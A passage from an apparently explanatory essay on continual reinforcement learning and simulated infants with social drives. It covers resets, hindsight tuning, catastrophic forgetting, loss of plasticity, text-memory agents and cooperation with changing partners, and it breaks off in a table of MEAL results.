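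With scattered pellets, food was nearly always in view, and PPO did better without resets. The comparison is not exact, because the unbroken games lasted longer and replaced eaten pellets. An agent that never shrinks can also reach the maximum size by eating for long enough. Still, the harm from removing resets seems to depend heavily on how easily the agent can return to a rewarding situation. When Mohamed and colleagues halved the number of scattered pellets, PPO's score in the unbroken game with shrinking mass fell from 4,018 to 144.

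DQN also needed a different way to explore. Its usual method, an occasional random move, was ineffective without resets, so the modified version could repeat a random move for many steps. A simulated infant stuck behind a sofa has the same problem, since one random twitch will not get it out but crawling in one direction for ten seconds might.

In games against a single opponent cell, DQN and SAC often got stuck in corners, and an aggressive opponent soon ate them. These games had resets, so resets do not always prevent this behaviour. PPO learned to keep away from an aggressive opponent in a large dish, but it never learned to grow and eat a harmless one.

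### A world with no corners

*Forager*, a simpler test by Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), gives more encouraging results. The agent walks over a grid collecting mushrooms and sees only the squares around it. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the right-hand edge appears on the left. The agent never dies and is never put back at a starting point. The mushrooms it eats disappear and others grow, at a rate the researcher can choose for each kind.

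In a large version of this world, where one object added 1 point and another subtracted 1, DQN learned for 10 million steps without a reset and eventually did about as well as a program that always walked to the nearest good object. The agent did not get trapped. The world had no corners where it could get stuck, and objects were common enough that it could usually see some.

The agent did worse when it had to look for things out of sight. In another version, mushrooms worth 30 points grew back slowly on one side of a gap, and mushrooms worth 1 point grew back quickly on the other. With a wide view, DQN ate the 1-point mushrooms and crossed over whenever the 30-point ones had grown back. When it could see only seven squares across, it nearly always stayed with the 1-point mushrooms and never learned to cross just to check whether the others had grown back.

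Tang and colleagues also changed the rewards on a hidden schedule. Every 250,000 steps, the good mushrooms moved to the other half of the world, while the two kinds looked the same as before. Both DQN and PPO fell well short of a search program that knew every reward, and PPO got worse over the 10 million steps. Part of this decline was loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn new things. Adding memory helped a great deal. Even a running average of recent rewards improved both agents, and a version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, came close to the search program.

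In the hardest version, the agent's actions change the world permanently. Once it has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different colour and reward replaces it. All the versions of PPO that Tang and colleagues tried stopped improving early and remained worse than the search programs, which had access to the current rewards.

Together, these experiments suggest that an agent can learn without resets. The difficulties come from dead ends, rewards that are hard to find again, and things the agent needs to remember, all of which are common in a simulated house.

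### Settings chosen with hindsight

The poor scores in AgarCL could also come partly from badly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and how often the agent explores. Researchers usually try many combinations of settings, run each for the agent's whole life and report the best. Mohamed and colleagues did not do this for the full game, because it would have fitted the agents to a life of exactly 160 million frames. They reused settings from one of the smaller games.

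Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, object to the usual practice of choosing an agent's settings by replaying its whole life. This uses information about everything that will happen in that life, including changes that the agent is supposed to find surprising. Nobody could do this for a robot that will work in a real building for years. The paper proposes choosing the settings on a small part of the life, such as the first 1 percent, and then keeping them fixed for a complete run.

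Mesbahi and colleagues trained DQN agents for lives of 10 million steps, choosing the settings based on the first 100,000. In one task, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, while the program swapped two parts of its view every 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the task never changed. The agents did well for about 100,000 steps, and then their performance collapsed.

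The chosen settings may explain why. For the catching task, the best learning rate was 0.001 in the short trial and 0.0001 in a trial over the whole life. For the pole task, the best rate of random actions was one step in 100 in the short trial and one in ten over the whole life. Fast learning and little exploration produce good results early, but they can ruin an agent's performance later in its life.

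Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) present a later version of the argument in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*. They report that all the algorithms do equally well when tuned on the agent's whole life, but that algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when tuning is limited to a fraction of it. Whole-life tuning can therefore hide the differences that a test of lifelong learning is meant to find.

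This is a problem for anyone testing a social drive, because a drive whose strength looks best after one percent of a simulated year (less than four days) may be useless by the end of the year. Sorg's fishing experiment showed the same pattern, with short lives favouring worms and long lives favouring fish. But Sorg found the best reward for long lives by scoring complete lives, which is a form of lifetime tuning.

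A reasonable solution is to choose settings using one set of lives and test them on another. The researcher could raise infants for full years in a hundred households, use the results to choose the learner's settings and the strength of the drive, and then test those choices by raising new infants in different households. The infants without the drive should get the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in tuning.

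### When to stop learning, and when to use episodes

Most reinforcement learning systems in real use stop learning when training ends, and their owners retrain them once performance has dropped. Behdin and colleagues (2026) argue against this practice in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. In their view, an agent that cannot behave optimally but still receives a reward signal faces "inherently a continual RL problem", and the best such agents never stop adapting. They are challenging a goal built into much of the field. The traditional agent looks for an optimal policy and stops learning once it has found one, as Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

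A simulated infant meets both of Behdin and colleagues' conditions, since it is far from optimal and its innate drives reward it throughout its life. Experiments with frozen networks also support these conditions. In an easier version of AgarCL with more food, Mohamed and colleagues froze PPO's policy after 32 million and 48 million steps. Both agents played well at first, but their performance later collapsed. In Forager, the agents that Tang and colleagues froze halfway could collect mushrooms properly only in the half of the world that had been good when they were frozen.

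Freezing does less harm in a simpler world. With four opponents and 500 pellets, the AgarCL policy frozen at 48 million steps kept working for as long as Mohamed and colleagues observed it, though the one frozen at 32 million collapsed. Because the collapse came after a delay, a frozen preference that held up in the experiments with virtual chicks and fish might not last for a simulated year, since those trials ran for only a few thousand steps.

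There are still strong practical reasons to use episodes. A full AgarCL run with SAC takes more than seven days on one machine and gives a single life, so even a small sample of ten lives takes more than seventy machine-days. Short games let Mohamed and colleagues separate the effect of shrinking mass from that of scattered food, which would have been nearly impossible in the full game. Testing whether an infant turns towards a face is also far more precise with ten thousand identical starts than with one long life in which faces appear at irregular times.

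### An infant stuck in a corner

Suppose a researcher gives a simulated infant a reward for touch and trains it in a house without ever resetting it. In its first hour, the infant flails its way into the corner behind the sofa. The caregiver stays in the kitchen and never touches it, so the critic learns that every situation is worth about the same. A year later, the infant is still in the corner. The researcher compares it with an infant that had no reward for touch, finds that neither spends time with the caregiver, and concludes that the reward has no effect, even though the first infant never received it.

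That conclusion would be wrong, because the drive had no effect in this run. Until the first touch, the reward is 0 at every step for both infants, so they will behave identically if they start with the same network and the same random numbers. The run tested only the infant's ability to explore.

The simplest safeguard is to count how often the drive produces a reward. If the infant has received three touches in a year, the researcher can learn almost nothing about the reward for touch from its behaviour. If it has received ten thousand and still wanders off, the drive is probably too weak, or the infant cannot learn from it. The researcher should also look at each infant separately. An average of 15 percent of the day spent with the caregiver could mean that seven out of ten infants never find her and three spend half the day with her.

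Farrahi and Mahmood's measure of exploration would also help, but low coverage points to a failure of exploration only when the reward is low as well. For example, an infant that sits in its mother's lap all day covers as little ground as one that stays behind the sofa.

To test whether the infant could have found the caregiver at all, the researcher could raise another infant that is rewarded equally for touching a warm lamp instead of people, and move the lamp along the caregiver's path from the first run. If this infant doesn't find the lamp either, the house is too hard to explore. If it finds the lamp and keeps going back, while the first infant ignores its caregiver after many touches, the problem lies in the drive or in how the caregiver responds.

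Another useful test is to save the stuck infant and put a copy of it beside the caregiver, with everyone's memories intact and learning still on. If the copy stays close, or comes back after she moves away, it probably has a working drive and had never received the reward. A copy of the infant without the drive should also be placed there, since any infant might stay near the caregiver for a while because it started there. If the first copy leaves, a newborn with the same drive should start from the same spot, to check whether a year in the corner has damaged the older infant's ability to learn.

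Remedies for poor exploration can distort the comparison. If the program makes an infant act more randomly whenever its reward stops rising, an infant that gets touches will act randomly at different times from one that gets none, and the two will differ in more than the drive. To prevent this, the researcher can record the temperature that sets the first infant's randomness throughout its life and impose the same schedule on the second. A novelty reward alone might draw an infant to its caregiver, a problem already seen with the virtual fish, so both infants need it.

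A more natural remedy is a caregiver who picks the infant up. Human newborns can't crawl into a corner, and they don't have to explore to discover touch, because someone picks them up several times a day. A simulated caregiver who does the same would provide the useful part of a body reset without erasing any history. But Hopper learned to fall because the program stood it up again, and an infant whose mother rescues it from corners may similarly learn to crawl into them. To an observer, the infant would seem to be avoiding its mother, even though it crawls into corners because that reliably gets it picked up.

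## Experiments on forgetting and on the loss of the ability to learn

An infant that explores well and gets plenty of touch can still fail a test of its drive because of catastrophic forgetting or loss of plasticity. Both build up over long training, so they rarely appear in brief experiments.

### One weight for two people

A neural network has no separate compartment for each person the infant knows, and many of its weights affect its response to everybody. Suppose a tiny predictor estimates how pleasant someone's company will be. It has one weight, a, for the sight of an adult, another, m, for the mother's voice, and a third, n, for the nanny's voice:

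mother's company = a + m

nanny's company = a + n

The weights for adult (a), mother (m) and nanny (n) all start at 0. Learning splits each correction equally between the weights in use. The infant first spends a month with its mother, whose company is worth 1, so a and m both rise to 0.5. The nanny then takes over for a month. She is brisk and confiscates toys, so her company is worth −1. The infant at first expects 0.5 because she is an adult. Correcting this error of 1.5 lowers a and n by 0.75 each. The prediction for the nanny is now correct, at −0.25 − 0.75 = −1, but the prediction for the mother has fallen from 1 to −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, although she was away all month.

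This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. The predictor could have fit both women perfectly with a = 0, m = 1 and n = −1, and it would have learned those values if the two had alternated from minute to minute. Alternating by month also helps eventually. If each woman has a second month, the nanny's second month lowers the prediction for the mother only to 0.81, but every newcomer disturbs the shared weight again.

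Full-sized agents forget too. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports forgetting in all three types of agent tested, including one that learns a model of its world. That agent may forget because its policy stays specific to one task, even though its world model carries over between tasks. A simulated infant might therefore still predict correctly how its mother will move, but no longer go to her.

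Poor performance on an old task can have causes other than forgetting. Meinert and colleagues describe work by Kessler and colleagues on agents that keep an old skill but can't tell when it applies. Suppose the mother comes for a whimper and the nanny only for a scream, and the infant can't tell whose footsteps it hears in the dark. If it screams at its mother, it may still remember that whimpering works with her. Meinert and colleagues also describe a "stability gap", in which an old ability drops sharply at the start of a change and then partly or fully recovers. An infant tested in the first minute after a handover could seem to have lost an attachment that is back by the evening.

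### Holding weights still

A network forgets when it changes too easily, and it has lost plasticity when it can no longer change in useful ways. It is hard to treat both problems because most remedies for forgetting hold old responses in place, while most remedies for lost plasticity make the network easier to change. At the extremes, freezing a network prevents forgetting but also stops learning, and randomising its weights again restores its ability to learn but erases what it learned before.

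Replay is the simplest remedy for forgetting. The program stores past steps and mixes some of them into each update, so the infant keeps learning about its mother during the nanny's month. Meinert and colleagues single out CLEAR, a method by Rolnick and colleagues that also trains the policy to imitate its own earlier actions. In experiments that cycled through several tasks, agents trained with CLEAR kept their old skills and learned a new test task about as fast late in training as early in training. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent can have both stability and plasticity, though it comes from a small set of episodic tasks.

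Replay over a whole childhood needs a lot of storage. One colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 12 kilobytes, so a year of 158 million steps takes about 1.9 terabytes. A laboratory can afford the disk, but it can't keep retraining the agent on everything stored there. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) notes that an agent could avoid forgetting by storing everything and retraining before every decision, but the computation for each retraining would grow at least in proportion to the amount stored. A buffer of the latest million steps covers little more than two days, so it would hold no images of the mother by the end of the nanny's third day. A million steps drawn at random from the whole year would still include her, but would contain less than one step, on average, from a ten-second quarrel.

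Replay also keeps training the infant on how people used to behave. If the mother has grown tired of false alarms, the stored steps still show her running to every cry.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, stores no experiences. After the infant has learned something, the program records each weight's value and estimates how important the weight is. It then adds a penalty to whatever the network is trying to minimise:

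total loss = loss on new experience + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢ* is its recorded value. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs depend on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all the weights.

EWC solves the problem of the two women. During the mother's month, a and m mattered equally and n didn't matter, so F is 1 for a and m and 0 for n. When the nanny arrives, the penalty eventually returns a and m to 0.5, and the whole correction is made to n, which falls to −1.5. The model then correctly predicts 1 for the mother and −1 for the nanny.

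The method stores only two extra numbers per weight, however long the infant lives, provided the program merges old penalties instead of keeping one for each period. But someone has to decide when to record the weights, and nothing in a household marks the right time. A variant by Aljundi and colleagues, which Meinert and colleagues discuss, records them when the prediction error levels off. Bagus and colleagues point out that researchers also often choose λ in hindsight.

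The penalty also resists correct changes, which is a bigger problem for social experiments. Suppose λ is 8 and the mother stops comforting the infant, so that her company is now worth 0. The infant's prediction will settle at 0.8, however many times she fails to comfort it. A researcher might mistake this effect of a term in the loss function for loyal attachment.

A third remedy is to add capacity. The program freezes the weights that handle old tasks and adds new ones for each new task. According to *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this prevents forgetting completely, but the network then grows with each new person the agent meets. PackNet, another method that Meinert and colleagues review, keeps the network the same size by giving each task some of the remaining free weights. If each person took half of the free weights, the tenth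 would get about a thousandth of the network. The program must also identify who is present as an input to the network, and the frozen weights can't be updated when somebody changes.

People mostly change gradually, so there is no obvious moment to record or freeze anything. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) argues that gradual change blurs the distinction between old and new experience, and proposes consolidating what the agent learns over several timescales at once. PT-DQN, the agent that learned in Jelly Bean World without resets, uses a simpler version. It adds a slowly changing estimate of each action's value to a fast one that fades. In the nursery, the slow estimate could reflect what the mother is usually like and the fast one her mood today.

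### An ant that forgets how to walk

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that ordinary networks gradually stop learning. In the first experiment, a network trained on 1,200 images to distinguish two kinds of object, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so falling scores would mean the network was learning less well. Early on it got up to 88 percent correct. By the 2,000th pair, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it did worse.

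In a second experiment, the network had to recognise a growing set of objects, from 5 kinds to 100. At first its earlier training helped, and it beat a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. It fell behind after 40 kinds and ended 5 percent less accurate, even though it had kept practising the old kinds.

The walking robots are closer to a simulated infant. A four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints earned reward for moving forwards, and the friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. On average over 100 runs, PPO, the standard algorithm from the AgarCL experiments, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. More surprisingly, when the friction never changed, the ant's reward still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Dohare and colleagues also found declines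 in two other simulated robots, in runs of up to 100 million steps.

Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, which is one week at the nursery's pace. At that pace, the ant was helpless before the end of its seventh week, even though it was reset at least every 1,000 steps. Episodic training avoids this failure only if total training is short, so restarting the scene every 100 seconds would not prevent it in a network that had to learn for a year.

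Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse on the unchanging floor to the ant forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to relearn it.

Many units in the networks had gone silent. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If it outputs zero for everything the agent encounters, the learning algorithm gets no information about how to adjust the unit's incoming weights, so the unit may stay silent permanently. The remaining units became more alike, and the weights grew larger.

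Part of the trouble came from Adam, the algorithm that set the size of each weight change. Adam divides a running average of the gradient (the direction and size of the proposed correction) by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, the latest gradient makes up a tenth of the first average but only a thousandth of the second, so one large gradient after a quiet period can produce a step about three times the learning rate. Dohare and colleagues changed the settings so that the latest gradient made up a hundredth of each average, which would reduce such a step to a tenth of the learning rate. This change made the ant's decline less severe but did not stop it.

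### Recycling the units nobody uses

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose is called continual backpropagation. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of output × total size of outgoing weights

Every so often, the program picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect on behaviour until learning changes those outgoing weights, and the program protects it from replacement for a while. With the settings used for the ant, the program replaces about one unit every 39 updates in a layer of 256 units.

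The method, combined with a mild penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), kept the ant learning with little or no loss of plasticity. A network trained with the method also learned the 5,000th pair of pictures in about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network. The method adds little computation and storage, because the program stores only a score and an age for each unit.

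But the score reflects only current experience, and Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address forgetting. Suppose some units respond only to the grandmother, and she goes away. After 1,000 updates, their scores have fallen to about 0.004 percent of their earlier values, and the program starts to recycle them. An infant using this method could easily get to know new people but fail to recognize her when she comes back. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score that includes past usefulness, which would help if the program could predict who was likely to return.

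### Does the ant stop learning, or stop trying?

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with changing friction, again with 100 runs, and found the same collapse in reward. In these robots, the policy computes an average action and adds random noise, whose typical size is σ (sigma). As PPO learned, σ shrank towards zero, and this accompanied the collapse in reward. The original study had not reported the change in σ.

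Their mathematics suggests why this is dangerous. When σ is small, a slight shift in the average action greatly changes how likely each action is. Under fairly mild assumptions, the gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the loss in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth of its value, the curvature rises a hundredfold, and a previously safe learning rate can wreck the policy. Lowering the learning rate to match prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward then stayed slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000.

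In the most telling experiment, Grieco and colleagues ran standard PPO without regularising the weights, but made the noise level σ change over time as it had in a run with L2 regularisation. The ant did about as well as with L2 regularisation. When they tested the final policies without noise, continual backpropagation scored 20 percent lower than either of these methods, contrary to the ranking in the original paper. They conclude that noise can fully explain why the remedies work on this benchmark.

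If this is right, some of what looks like an inability to learn is really a lack of exploration.

An infant that has stopped varying its actions can't discover that its grandmother likes a different game. But the result covers only one algorithm with one kind of noise, and it can't explain the picture experiments, where the network takes no actions.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, offer an explanation that covers both. In a simplified network, the error on a new task splits into independent parts, and each part shrinks at its own rate:

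error left after K updates = (1 − ηc)ᴷ × error at the start

Here η is the learning rate and c is the curvature in one direction, which determines how quickly the network can learn in that direction. If ηc is 0.01, 500 updates remove more than 99 percent of the error in that direction, but if ηc is 0.00001, they remove only half a percent. In the picture experiment, an ordinary network still had many directions with enough curvature to learn at the 50th task, but nearly all of them were flat by the 300th.

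Their remedy, which combines L2 regularisation with a bonus for keeping the network's internal features varied, preserved plasticity in all four of their tests, including the ant. The loss of plasticity has replicated well, but the ranking of the remedies has not. L2 regularisation alone failed on the pairs of pictures, and continual backpropagation failed on the growing set of objects, though each had worked on that test in the original study by Dohare and colleagues.

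The two explanations may partly describe the same process, because Grieco and colleagues also prove that shrinking noise leaves the curvature concentrated in a few directions. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the loss of learning ability to gradients that weaken during training, whereas Grieco and colleagues find that gradients grow, so a remedy that suits one learning algorithm may not suit another.

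A simulated household would also be noisier than most test environments. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added controlled noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents in three control tasks. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in the harder tasks, but it could help the network stay plastic in easier settings. The loss was most pronounced early in training, which is worrying for anyone simulating a childhood. In the hardest conditions, the main problem was instead unstable value estimates, which remedies for lost plasticity would not necessarily fix.

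### Memories kept as text

Agents built on large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can avoid both failures by leaving the network unchanged. The surrounding program stores the agent's experiences as text and, at each step, shows the model either the whole history or a few entries that seem relevant. New experience can't overwrite old weights, and the model can learn from late entries as easily as from early ones, as long as it can find and use the relevant ones.

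*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with others whose weights kept changing. The agents played computer-generated text games with unfamiliar objects, recipes and rules, for up to 500 steps without a reset. Each step stood for ten minutes, so a full run covered about three and a half days. The researchers counted the completed stages of the main quest and asked each agent multiple-choice questions about the game world and about what it had done. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a fairly easy game called Mark. Before playing, the model answered 9 percent of the questions about the game world correctly.

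| Agent | Stages completed, of 17 | Correct about the world | Correct about its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches its stored notes | 1 | 34% | 30% |
| Sees only its last few steps | 6 | 26% | 22% |
| Changes its weights | 0 | 4% | 2% |
| Changes its weights and sees its last few steps | 7 | 4% | 5% |

The agents that changed their weights knew less about the world after playing than before. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on the game damaged the model's general language ability. Yet one of these agents got furthest in the quest, though the difference between 6 and 7 stages means little with one run per agent. A researcher who looked only at progress would have missed the memory loss. A simulated infant could likewise keep visiting its mother out of habit after forgetting nearly everything about her.

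A stronger model made much better use of stored text. GPT-5 with its whole history in view finished Mark in 192 steps. In a harder game, Remnant, it completed 3 of 24 stages, while a human player completed 9. Later models may well do better, but rereading the whole history will still take a lot of computation. In Remnant, GPT-5 processed an average of about 52,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per step, compared with 2,000 to 3,400 for typical agents with shorter memories. A year at ten minutes per step is about 52,600 steps, and if the history kept growing at the same rate, the average would exceed 5 million tokens per step.

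Agents also did not always act on facts they could see. Some agents with complete histories repeated an action after reading several messages that it was forbidden.

### Knowing that someone was kind

Suppose a language-model infant's notes include the sentence "The nanny comforted me when I fell." The model reads this and treats her warmly because of what it learned about people from human writing before the simulation began. If the designer removed the reward for touch, the note would remain and the infant would probably be just as warm, so an experiment with this infant would reveal very little about the drive for touch.

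In an infant whose weights learn from reward, the nanny's comfort changes what the infant wants. In Byrnes's model, her comfort trains a Thought Assessor to respond to her, and the infant will then seek her out even if it has no record of why. The language-model infant knows her only through its notes. If the researcher deletes them, it will no longer recognize her, and if the researcher copies them to another infant with the same model, that infant should treat her as an old friend even though she has never touched it.

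The difference isn't absolute, because the program could write each reward into the notes, and a capable model could work out which people bring high scores and seek them out. The drive would then influence behaviour, but only through reasoning about a number, a bit like deciding to visit someone after reading in your old diary that you used to love them.

Changing the weights is not enough either. The agents in the table that changed their weights trained on records of their own observations, reasoning and actions, not on reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which uses reward, with the small model in Remnant. The agent completed no stages when it learned from one game. It completed one when it learned from 16 copies of the game at once, but a creature with a single life can't learn that way.

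Text still has an advantage for debts and reputations, because a designer can give a nanny a grudge by writing "the infant bit me twice this week" in her notes. The two methods could be combined by using a fixed language model for perception and memory and letting the drive train a small predictor of comfort on top. The language model's internal patterns would not drift, so the predictor would not lose track of the mother the way a frozen imprinting detector might. It could still forget her as the three-weight predictor did, so it would need its own protection against forgetting.

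### Checking the network before judging the drive

Suppose an infant ignores its mother after a month with the nanny. Its attachment may have faded, it may no longer recognise her, or it may have forgotten how to get her attention. To test recognition, the researcher can freeze a copy of the infant and train a separate classifier to tell the mother from strangers using only the activity inside the infant's network. The researcher should also run this test on a newborn's random network, because the classifier may succeed there too if the mother looks very different from everyone else.

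The researcher can check whether the infant has also lost interest in a favourite toy that disappeared for the same month. If it has, general forgetting is the likelier explanation. The researcher can also let one copy of the infant live with its mother again and another with a stranger who behaves exactly as she does. If the first copy becomes attached much sooner, the infant had retained some trace of its mother.

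A drive that starts late needs a different check. Suppose a designer switches on an interest in other children at the age of five, and the child's behavior doesn't change. By then the child has lived through almost 800 million steps, about eight times as many as in the longest robot runs by Dohare and colleagues, so its network may have stopped learning long before. Testing the child on an unrelated puzzle of similar difficulty would help to check this, as with the infant that ignored its grandmother. The researcher could also make a copy of the child that keeps the drive but acts more randomly for a while, as the work on σ suggests. If the copy begins to play with other children, the original had probably stopped exploring.

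A designer can also mistake lost plasticity for a successful result. If the infant's first friends influence it more than any later ones, the designer may conclude that the drive has a sensitive period, when the network has only become worse at learning.

Comparing infants with and without the drive doesn't remove these problems, because the drive itself may affect the network. A strong reward for touch will change how an infant's weights are updated, and the infant may lose plasticity sooner. Both infants should therefore take the same non-social learning tests at every age. If only the infant with the drive starts to fail them, its later indifference to people may come from a loss of plasticity, which would be no reason to doubt the drive in a child.

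## Experiments with partners who change

Even if an infant's network stays healthy, the people around it change. Suppose a cry that used to bring someone within seconds now takes a minute. A new nanny may have replaced the old one, the mother may have hurt her knee, or she may have grown tired of the infant's false alarms. The infant experiences the same delay in each case, but its own behaviour caused the delay only in the last.

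### The sandpit and the swing

Suppose a child and a playmate each choose between the sandpit and the swing every afternoon. The child gets a reward of 1 if they meet at the sandpit, 2 if they meet at the swing and 0 if they miss each other. The playmate goes to the sandpit with probability q, which starts at 0.8. At first, the child's average reward is 0.8 at the sandpit and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 at the swing, so the sandpit is the better choice.

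The simplest change is to replace the playmate with one whose q is 0.1, which makes the swing worth 1.8. The child must then learn a new habit while remembering the old one in case the first playmate comes back.

A partner can also change independently of the child. Suppose the playmate is getting bored with sand, and q falls by 0.01 a day whatever the child does. After two weeks, the swing is the better choice. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected reward can change in this way while its own policy stays the same.

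Finally, the playmate may adapt to the child:

new q = old q + 0.1 × (a − old q)

Here a is 1 if the child has just chosen the sandpit and 0 if it chose the swing. After ten afternoons, q is 0.93 for a child who always chose the sandpit and 0.28 for one who always chose the swing. The two children started with identical playmates and now have very different ones because of their own choices. Apart from the starting value, whose influence shrinks over time, q is a weighted average of the child's past choices, so those choices now shape its environment.

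A child that always takes the better immediate option will go to the sandpit forever and earn at most 1 a day. Two afternoons at the swing would lower q to 0.65, making the swing the better option, and after that the reward there would climb towards 2. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of setting an active Markov game, in which agents can influence how one another's policies change but can't rewrite them directly.

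Those two afternoons help only if the playmate adapts. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent with some partners that follow one fixed convention and others that can switch between several. The agent learns to test what its partner can do and to steer it towards the best convention they can share. It did better than earlier methods when its partners could follow more than one convention.

If the program restores the playmate's memory every evening, q is 0.8 again each morning, and a child with an adaptable playmate will never discover that the swing could become worthwhile. The same reset would stop an independently changing playmate from getting bored, but it would not affect a playmate with a fixed q, because that playmate has no memory.

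The mathematics also gets harder when the other agents learn. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), ordinary single-agent algorithms are enough if the other agents don't learn, but lose their guarantees if they do. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) recovers a guarantee for partners who change slowly. Over T episodes, if the partner's policy changes by at most about T^(−α) from one episode to the next, the learner's total loss from not knowing better grows no faster than T^(1 − 3α/7), for α up to 1.75. For example, over a million meetings and ignoring constants, α = 1 lets the partner change by a millionth each time and limits the average loss per meeting to about 0.003. If α is 0.1, the partner may change by a quarter each time, but the limit rises to 0.55. A mother who changes abruptly after a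 bereavement would break the α = 1 condition in a single day.

In a simulation, a researcher can test whether a partner is adapting to the infant by saving the partner's state and running two copies from it, one with the original infant and one with a scripted infant that behaves differently. If both copies become slower to respond at the same rate, the cause is probably something other than the infant's behavior, such as the partner's bad knee.

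### Five strangers at cards

Replacing partners is the easiest change to study because each partner can stay fixed. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan et al., 2021) introduces a test of this based on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so good pairs rely on conventions about what a hint means. Agents that play well with copies of themselves can score close to zero when paired with each other.

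Nekoei and colleagues trained more than 100 agents, picked one as the learner and had it play with five others in turn. They measured forgetting as the learner's best earlier score with a partner minus its current score with that partner, on a scale where 1 is a perfect game. Without protection against forgetting, the learner finished with an average score of 0.39 and an average forgetting of 0.60.

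In another version of the test, the learner first played briefly with each old partner and updated its network. This raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.52, so testing immediately can overstate how much skill the learner has lost. Fifty updates helped much more than ten, but further updates added little.

Replacing the Adam algorithm with plain gradient descent cut forgetting from 0.60 to 0.15 without any other remedy. But with gradient descent, the brief practice brought no improvement. The learner forgot less about its old partners partly because it was slow to adjust to any partner. In a simulated child, an observer could easily mistake this slowness for loyalty.

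Meeting several partners also helped learners play with unfamiliar agents. One learner that replayed old games raised its score with them from 8.2 to 16.3 out of 25, but its score with a copy of itself fell by 3 points. All the partners were frozen. Nekoei and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, extending the test to partners who learn was "extremely difficult for current methods".

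### A hundred kitchens

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of agents that must keep cooperating while their circumstances change. It was first released in 2025, and the experiments with changing partners were added later. The test is based on Overcooked, a game in which agents share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. All the agents receive the same reward.

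A program generates new kitchens at three levels of difficulty. The easiest are six or seven squares across, and one agent can often do everything alone. The hardest are ten or eleven squares across, and walls often split them so that the agents have to pass ingredients over a counter. The score is the number of soups delivered divided by the number that one perfect agent could deliver, so a score above 1 requires cooperation.

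To measure forgetting, Tomilin and colleagues compare the score in an earlier kitchen with the score there at the end of its training:

drop = (score after training − score now) ÷ score after training

A fall from 1.6 to 1.2 counts as a drop of 0.25, since 0.4 is a quarter of 1.6, and an improvement counts as zero. The drops are averaged over the rest of the run, with more weight on those soon after training.

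They compared eight methods on sequences of 20 kitchens, with two agents learning together.

| Method | How it protects old skills | Score, easy | Score, hard | Forgetting, easy | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No protection | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| EWC | Holds important weights in place | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Online EWC | Same, but old constraints fade | 1.61 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
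| MAS | Holds weights that most affect the output | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Online MAS | Same, but old constraints fade | 1.63 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| AGEM | Blocks updates that conflict with stored experience | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ER-ACE | Replays stored experience | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| PackNet | Gives each kitchen its own part of the network | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

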